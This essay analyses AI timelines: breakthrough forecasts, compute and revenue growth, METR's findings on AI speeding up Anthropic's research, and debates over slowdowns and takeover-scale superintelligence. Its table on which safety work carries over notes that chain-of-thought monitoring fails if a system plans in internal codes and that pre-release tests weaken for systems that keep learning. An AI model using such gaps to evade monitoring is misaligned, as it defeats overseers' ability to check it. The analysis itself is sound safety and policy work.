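The answer depends heavily on the choice of the last comparable event. These are the results for other landmarks on Alexander's list, counting from 2026:

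| Last comparable breakthrough | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 60% | 83% | 2028 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 43% | 71% | 2030 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 25% | 53% | 2035 |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16% | 38% | 2042 |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 5% | 14% | 2085 |

Someone who thinks language models only need to keep learning after release might choose one of the first two rows. LeCun would keep deep learning but replace the language model as the centre of the system, which suggests the third row. Marcus wants a larger change. We can't tell from the formula who is right, so it mostly converts an opinion about how much is missing into a date.

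Major advances are also hard to recognise when they appear. The transformer paper was about machine translation, and few readers in 2017 would have ranked it with the invention of deep learning. The next comparable advance may already have been published, in which case the count should start from a different year.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People are asking about the next breakthrough because AI has just made rapid progress, so the present may not be a typical moment in the gap. The formula also has such a heavy tail that the average wait is infinite. With a = 9, there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years.

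A simpler assumption is that breakthroughs arrive at random, on average once every nine years. This gives almost the same chance of a breakthrough in the next three years as Lindy's law does, 28%, but only about one chance in 8,000 of waiting more than 81 years. The Lindy estimate therefore depends less on the choice of assumption for the near future than for the distant future.

A more serious problem is that one breakthrough may not be enough. At the same average rate, the chance of two is 4.5% within three years and 26% within nine. LeCun's design needs a way to train several modules together, and Sutton wants an agent that never stops learning. If each of these requires a separate discovery as hard as the transformer, Alexander's dates are much too early. Ruthenis, though a sceptic, thought few insights remained and guessed that finding them would take 5 to 15 years from 2025.

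### More researchers and faster adoption

Counting in years also doesn't account for how much research people do each year. Alexander argues that later discoveries take more work because the easiest come first, but that fields also attract more researchers, and the two effects usually cancel out. If they do, counting years is reasonable.

If research effort doubles every five years and discoveries get no harder, Lindy's law can be applied to effort instead of time. The median wait would then be the time it takes to do as much research again as has been done since 2017, which is just under four years instead of nine. Discoveries have surely become somewhat harder, so four years is too short. Alexander regards his own estimate as an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast and AI will soon add to it.

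A new idea also needs time to become a useful system. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which developers would not have to repeat. A laboratory that believed in a new method in 2030 could immediately devote a data centre full of chips to it.

This works only if the new method suits those chips. Lunt notes that recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, are hard to run in parallel and therefore more expensive to train. A method that learns from physical experience would also need robots or very good simulators, which are scarcer than chips. Alexander expects that if progress stalls, laboratories will try the proposals they already have and resume progress within months. That seems too confident, because researchers have barely tested those proposals at scale.

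### Why the years before 2030 matter more

For more than a decade, developers have increased computing power much faster than chips have improved, by spending more. This can't continue indefinitely. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it will cost $81 billion after four years and $2.2 trillion after seven. Once budgets stop growing, growth in computing power will have to slow to the rate at which chips get cheaper.

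How soon a new approach arrives depends partly on revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total growth would have sped up even if neither company's did.

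Growth like this can pay for several more large increases in computing power, but it must soon slow. An industry that earned $100 billion a year and grew eightfold annually would earn over $50 trillion after three years, or roughly 40% of the world economy. Chip factories and power plants also take years to build. Computing power could therefore keep growing quickly until about 2030 and then slow, unless AI companies are earning about a trillion dollars a year by then.

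If breakthroughs depend on computing power, they are more likely in years when it grows quickly. Suppose that each tenfold increase carries a 20% chance of the missing discovery, and that computing power grows fourfold a year until the end of 2030 and 1.4-fold a year afterwards. The chance of the discovery is then about 42% in the four years from 2027 to 2030, but only 16% in the ten years after that. The remaining 42% falls after 2040. Under these assumptions, a forecaster could consistently think that 2029 is a likely year for the discovery and that the wait may be very long if it passes without one.

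The same reasoning applies to the number of researchers, which can't keep growing faster than the rest of the workforce forever. But this reasoning is much weaker if the field lacks an idea that someone could test cheaply, as with AlexNet and the transformer. It would also be weaker if AI itself could do the research, because the amount of research would no longer depend on how many people a laboratory could hire.

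### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI doing AI research comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae, METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and three times.

Part of the evidence is public. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate, published with the small model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and newer internal models raised it. thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could still have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate.

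METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but is very uncertain about that figure. If the rate of progress has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

Anthropic's staff report far larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

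Yet even if each person gains a lot, the company may gain much less. Suppose researchers spend half of a project's time waiting for experiments to run. If they did everything else 12 times as fast, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming each line is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is generous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

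METR's estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary, says that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look too large. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much better the models were in practice.

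Outsiders can't weigh all this because Anthropic redacted so much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR did publish some conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports one of them, that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

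The public scores are good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up. The claim that AI caused most of the speedup depends much more on METR's judgment, and METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the data. Their judgment still deserves a lot of weight, because the staff had seen the figures and many of them had not expected so large an effect.

### Would faster research find a new approach sooner?

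If AI doubled the pace of every kind of research, Alexander's median wait would fall from nine years to four and a half. But METR measured how fast Anthropic improves language models on well-defined tasks. AI may help much less with finding a different way for machines to learn, because that depends more on choosing what to work on. Models still do little better than chance at judging which of two AI safety proposals is more promising, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

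Jakub Pachocki thinks this could change suddenly. In his essay for OpenAI, he argues that discussions of AI automating research overlook its most important part, the search for better pretraining algorithms. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a new model suddenly began to solve them one after another. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but it has a long history of simple ideas that people missed for years. Pachocki therefore thinks there could "conceivably" be a similarly rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

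He doesn't claim that it has begun, but he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

The transformer shows how long such missed ideas can delay progress. Patel summarises an unpublished argument by Anthropic's Sholto Douglas that people could have invented it two years earlier. On Alexander's dates, the transformer came seven years after deep learning, so a tireless reader of the literature might have cut that gap to five. That would be a worthwhile but modest gain. AI would have to find several such ideas in quick succession to produce the avalanche Pachocki describes.

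Testing will also take longer than it did in mathematics. A computer can check a proof in minutes or hours, but a new training method may look good in a small model and fail in a large one, so it must also be tested in large models. Each large test uses chips that a laboratory could have used for something else. Small experiments need little compute, though, so an AI with poor judgment could still make progress by trying thousands of ideas and keeping the few that lower the loss.

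Better pretraining would not be a paradigm shift, since the system would still learn in the same way from the same kind of data. It would help most if language models are already on the right path. If they lack the ability to learn lastingly from experience, AI researchers would need to work towards a different measure, such as how much an agent improves at a job over six months. Each test of that would take six months unless someone finds a shortcut.

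### From 2027 to 2040

Forecasters currently disagree by more than a decade, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI does all AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Recent progress in automating research will continue to the end |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 | AI research will yield to the skills that solved open mathematics problems |
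| Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years, possibly within a few | Skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others |
| Alexander | A new paradigm as important as the transformer | 25% by 2029, median 2035 | Breakthroughs keep arriving at about the same pace |
| Ruthenis, in 2025 | A different approach reaches AGI | Roughly 2030 to 2040 | Scaling will fail, but few insights are missing |
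| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Better software alone probably won't make progress explode |

The earliest dates depend on extending recent trends. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of such figures, quoted by thezvi, has Claude leading most of the work by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the last tenth of the work may be much harder than the first, since people will hand over the easiest tasks first. OpenAI has a less aggressive target, which is to have a model that can advance deep learning research by March 2028.

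Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, agree that AI will do much more of the research. In their November debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil said their main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a laboratory's supply of chips and real-world data stays fixed, but AI finds ways to use them more efficiently. This yields better AI, which finds further improvements, until systems are many orders of magnitude more efficient.

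The timing depends on whether each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes a year. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the last, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take just over three years. If each takes 20% longer than the last, the same improvement takes 26 years. The first year looks the same in both cases, and METR's estimate of doubled progress at one company doesn't yet show which one applies. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this finding.

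*AI 2027* shows how much depends on the size of the speed-up. According to Lunt, its forecasters thought people would need 19 years to get from AI that matches the best human researchers to AI that far exceeds them. They assumed AI would make research 25 times as fast, which reduces this to about nine months. At the twofold speed-up METR found, it would take nine and a half years. Lunt objects that both the 19 years and the factor of 25 are guesses, and that the forecast's long mathematical appendix makes them look firmer than they are.

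Patel's position is closer to Kokotajlo's, because Patel expects language models to discover whatever they lack. His forecast fails if those discoveries depend on judgment that no laboratory can measure. Amodei's view depends less on AI doing research, because he thinks the ingredients he identified in 2017, such as computing power and data, are still enough. The results on freelance projects support his view more than the results on research proposals do.

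Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. In *AI #194*, thezvi warns that if 2027 passes quietly, some people will declare that everyone who took an early date seriously has been discredited. But even if no such AI exists by the start of 2029, a reader who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should become only about 62% confident in Erdil's, since he gave that outcome about an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gave it a little under 50%.

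## What would a slower path change?

If general agentic intelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2027, how much the extra years help will depend on the cause of the delay. Language models might reach a technical ceiling while companies keep building data centres. Organisations might take years to adopt what models can already do, in which case the models keep improving and only their effects are delayed. Or companies and governments might slow development on purpose, and could speed it up again.

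### What the extra years could buy

Much of the work that would make powerful AI safer is slow. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, have to find problems, develop fixes and check that the fixes still work in stronger models. Legislatures take years to pass laws, and agencies then have to hire people who can enforce them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a July letter in which 1,224 employees of AI companies made a similar case for having the option to take more time.

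A ceiling would provide the same time as the deliberate slowdown Amodei and the employees had in mind, but without a treaty or inspectors. It would also hold back Chinese laboratories as much as American ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. In his view, researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. A ceiling that held until the mid-2030s might give them enough time. But people would have to use that time, and a long stall could make funders and politicians lose interest.

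### A new method with the chips already in place

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns like the brain, believes that language models have a ceiling but does not find this reassuring. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he notes that the human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units. With this one design, humans learned to farm, program computers and build rockets, though evolution did not prepare them for any of these. He concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning method that nobody has found yet.

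Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, which in Byrnes's view also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's Go programs did. Most of the research would therefore happen before the system could do anything a language model can't, while few people were paying attention. Once it could, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 more person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario puts millions of person-years between the same two stages.

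He also expects the method to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation would be about 2 × 10^22 operations, which ten data-centre chips could perform in 23 days at 10^15 operations a second each.

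Now suppose that a large data centre has 500,000 chips, each of which does the work of five gaming cards:

500,000 × 5 = 2.5 million copies

If each copy of an AI system needed one gaming card's worth of computing power, a data centre with the equivalent of 2.5 million cards could run 2.5 million copies as soon as the first one existed. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about ten million full-time employees. Forty such data centres could run 100 million copies. But if each copy needed 1,000 cards, one data centre could run only 2,500.

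A delay could make the change more abrupt, because the chips would keep accumulating. If their number doubled every year, all these figures would be 32 times as large after a five-year ceiling. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a similar buildup before ChatGPT. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and vast quantities of text were in digital form, so language models could spread very fast once they worked. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown about a thousandfold, so the next method would start with far more.

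A ceiling would probably slow this growth, since companies would buy fewer chips if bigger training runs stopped producing better models. The existing chips would also be in use serving paying customers, but a company that owned a data centre could reassign its chips if it found something much more valuable to run on them.

If Byrnes is right about computing power, governments would struggle to control the new method. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, so inspecting the largest data centres would help only slightly. Campaigns against language models could backfire, because researchers who want to replace these models can say that they dislike them too.

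### Would the change be so sudden?

The commenter who wrote the longest reply to Byrnes's essay accepts that a new method might be much better but expects weaker versions to come first. Developers would make up for the inefficiency of these early versions by running them on huge clusters, and would combine them with language models. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

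A simple core also doesn't guarantee quick progress. The commenter notes that a 30-page guide could explain most of how a modern language model works, yet developing one took many years of research. Developers could also train an early brain-like system on human text, even though the brain itself learns with little imitation. This would make the system useful sooner and at a lower level of ability.

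Byrnes cites Go as a case where AI went from skilled human play to far beyond it with little extra work. The commenter measures that gap at about 5.5 standard deviations of human players' skill, and estimates that crossing it takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, the commenter expects each tenfold increase in computing power to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best people. If that rate held across the whole gap, crossing it would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power. Developers might manage a 30- to 300-fold increase with chips they already have, but a 40,000-fold increase would take years of building more computing capacity or making the method more efficient.

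Byrnes argues that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that lets a system become impressive but keeps it from becoming superhuman even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. He adds that once researchers understood the brain in outline, 100,000 neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details.

The commenter has the stronger argument, because inefficiency is a plausible bottleneck and the estimate of one gaming card depends on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes. The alternatives built so far have also improved gradually. V-JEPA 2, for example, gained only a few percentage points from a bigger network and more data. But a year or so of warning is very little time to write and pass a law.

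Events have also weakened Byrnes's assumption that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines or code editors. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant, undiscovered solution, and Claude has since done much of the work of proving it. If language models help to find the new method, the leading laboratories will probably find it first, because they have the best models and the most chips. Governments would then have only a few well-known companies to supervise, at least at the start.

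### Which safety work would carry over?

Most current alignment research studies language models, and some of it depends on features that another design might not have.

| Current work | What it relies on | With a different design |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the chain of thought | The system reasons in words | Fails if the system plans in internal codes |
| Testing abilities before release | The system stays the same after the test | Much weaker if the system keeps learning |
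| Training on written principles | The system learns its behaviour largely from text | Uncertain |
| Identifying concepts inside the network | Access to the network's internal activity | Some methods carry over, but most findings don't |
| Finding flaws in reward schemes | The system learns from reward | Carries over to designs that use reward |
| Securing weights and isolating systems under test | Ordinary computer security | Carries over |
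| Outside evaluators and incident reports | Knowing who the developers are | Carries over unless small groups can build the system |

The problem is clearest in testing. An AI that keeps learning might be unable to design a dangerous virus on the day of the test but work out how a month later. Evaluators would have to measure how fast it learns and keep testing it for as long as it was in use.

Many laboratories also plan to have AI do much of the alignment research. Byrnes doubts that this would work with the new kind of system. He considers inventing superintelligence easier than alignment research, so a system able to help with alignment would already be close to inventing superintelligence. Language models could still help, and the mathematics results suggest they would be more useful than he expected.

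More would carry over if the new system kept a language model as a component, as LeCun proposes. Researchers could keep monitoring that component, but their methods would miss the dangerous part if another module chose the actions. Byrnes therefore wants people to study the safety of brain-like AI, and plan how to test it in isolation, while the approach still looks irrelevant. This is sensible even if he is wrong about the speed, since such research costs little compared with a large training run.

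### When organisations set the pace

AI could also change the world slowly even if its capabilities have no ceiling. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect models to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit their effects more than the pace of model improvement will. Two of them made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Both were transformative, but people had to reorganise their work before getting most of the benefit.

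Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Suppose that discovering a drug takes three years and testing it takes seven. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3. Halving the trial time as well brings the total down to 3.8 years, a larger saving than the one from AI.

They conclude that governments should reform the institutions that delay the benefits, for instance by finding out when computer simulations could replace part of a trial. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they also want society to become more resilient to misuse and accidents instead of relying mainly on aligned models. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

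Byrnes argues that new uses of AI won't each need their own development work. People all have roughly the same brain design, and someone who wants to learn industrial design can learn it. An AI with the same ability could fit itself into a company much as a new employee does. This is a good reply where adoption is slow because the software is awkward to use, but not where the delay has another cause. For example, a more intelligent system can't find out any sooner whether a drug causes heart problems after five years.

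Slow adoption also gives little protection against some of the risks. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't need a regulator's approval, and neither does a laboratory that uses AI to build better AI. Anthropic already has Claude write most of its code. The dangerous abilities could therefore come faster than the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that research will speed up so easily, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers produced by leading agents. Their case for resilience doesn't depend on that doubt, and would be more urgent if research did speed up that easily.

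Adoption would also continue under a capability ceiling. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that, given enough data centres, existing models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. AI could therefore keep displacing workers and adding to economic growth after its capabilities stopped improving.

### What a six-week delay achieves

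On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment first, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were joining them.

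The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, added the delay to its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

The effect is so small because Anthropic has delayed only one training run, and its researchers can keep improving the training recipe with smaller experiments. The model that starts training in January should therefore be better than the one that would have started in November. Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. The AI Futures Project estimates that it will make up for more than nine-tenths.

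Waiting periods slow progress more in the same model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next one, as an experiment. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and could do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model. Lifland stresses that all these estimates are very uncertain.

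The length of the delay also doesn't capture everything Anthropic is doing. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that could matter more than a slightly later date. But outsiders can't easily check what the company does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. Its author still believes the delay is real, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

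Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much slowing down is necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. He thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the American lead.

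That lead might shrink less than people fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer to learn from them. This makes a slowdown of several months look feasible for one country acting alone, but does little to make a slowdown of many years feasible.

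Unused chips can also accumulate during a deliberate slowdown. If a treaty stopped large training runs for three years but let companies keep building data centres, the first run afterwards could be far larger than the last one before the treaty. Limits on large runs also wouldn't affect the researchers Byrnes worries about, who work with small models and publish openly.

### How to plan without knowing the date

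In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes two kinds of bad plan. One takes too long if superintelligence arrives in 2027. The other assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. Avoiding both mistakes means comparing what each measure would achieve in each case, instead of planning only for the likelier date.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that very powerful AI arrives early, which is roughly Erdil's estimate for the years before 2029. The other values here are invented. Good security or a general slowdown would each prevent 50 units of harm in the early case and none in the late case. Security would impose a burden equal to 2 units of harm, a general slowdown 20, and a ten-year research programme on other designs 5. The research programme would come too late to help in the early case but would prevent 20 units of harm in the late one.

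| Measure | Net value if early | Net value if late | Expected value at 20% early | Expected value at 50% early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve security and outside testing now | +48 | −2 | +8 | +23 |
| Slow all development now | +30 | −20 | −10 | +5 |
| Build the means to slow down for 2 units, and use them only if the early case appears | +28 | −2 | +4 | +13 |
| Start ten years of research on the safety of other designs | −5 | +15 | +11 | +5 |

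Improving security is worthwhile even though the late case is four times as likely, because it costs little and could prevent a lot of harm. A measure that helps only in the early case is worth taking if

chance of the early case > cost / harm prevented

This gives a threshold of 4% for security and 40% for slowing all development. Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50%, so he and Erdil should agree about security and disagree about slowing all development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend measures like security, which would do little damage if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

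A measure's value depends on how much harm it prevents, not on the size of the disaster. If better security prevented only 5 units of harm in the early case, its expected value would be 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1, however terrible that case was. The concern that a measure would prevent little harm is real, since thezvi has seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well.

The last row covers the opposite mistake of preparing only for the early case. Byrnes notes that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for retirement and infrastructure, so a distant date is no reason to delay the research. The research takes different people and far less money than securing a data centre, so society can do both.

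The employees' letter asks for something like the third row, tools that governments could use later if they had to. Such tools are useful only if the signs appear early enough to act on. With language models, the signs probably would appear early enough, because METR and others track how fast the models improve. If a new method went from obscurity to superintelligence in a few months, as Byrnes expects, governments might have no time to use the tools, and only measures already in place would help.
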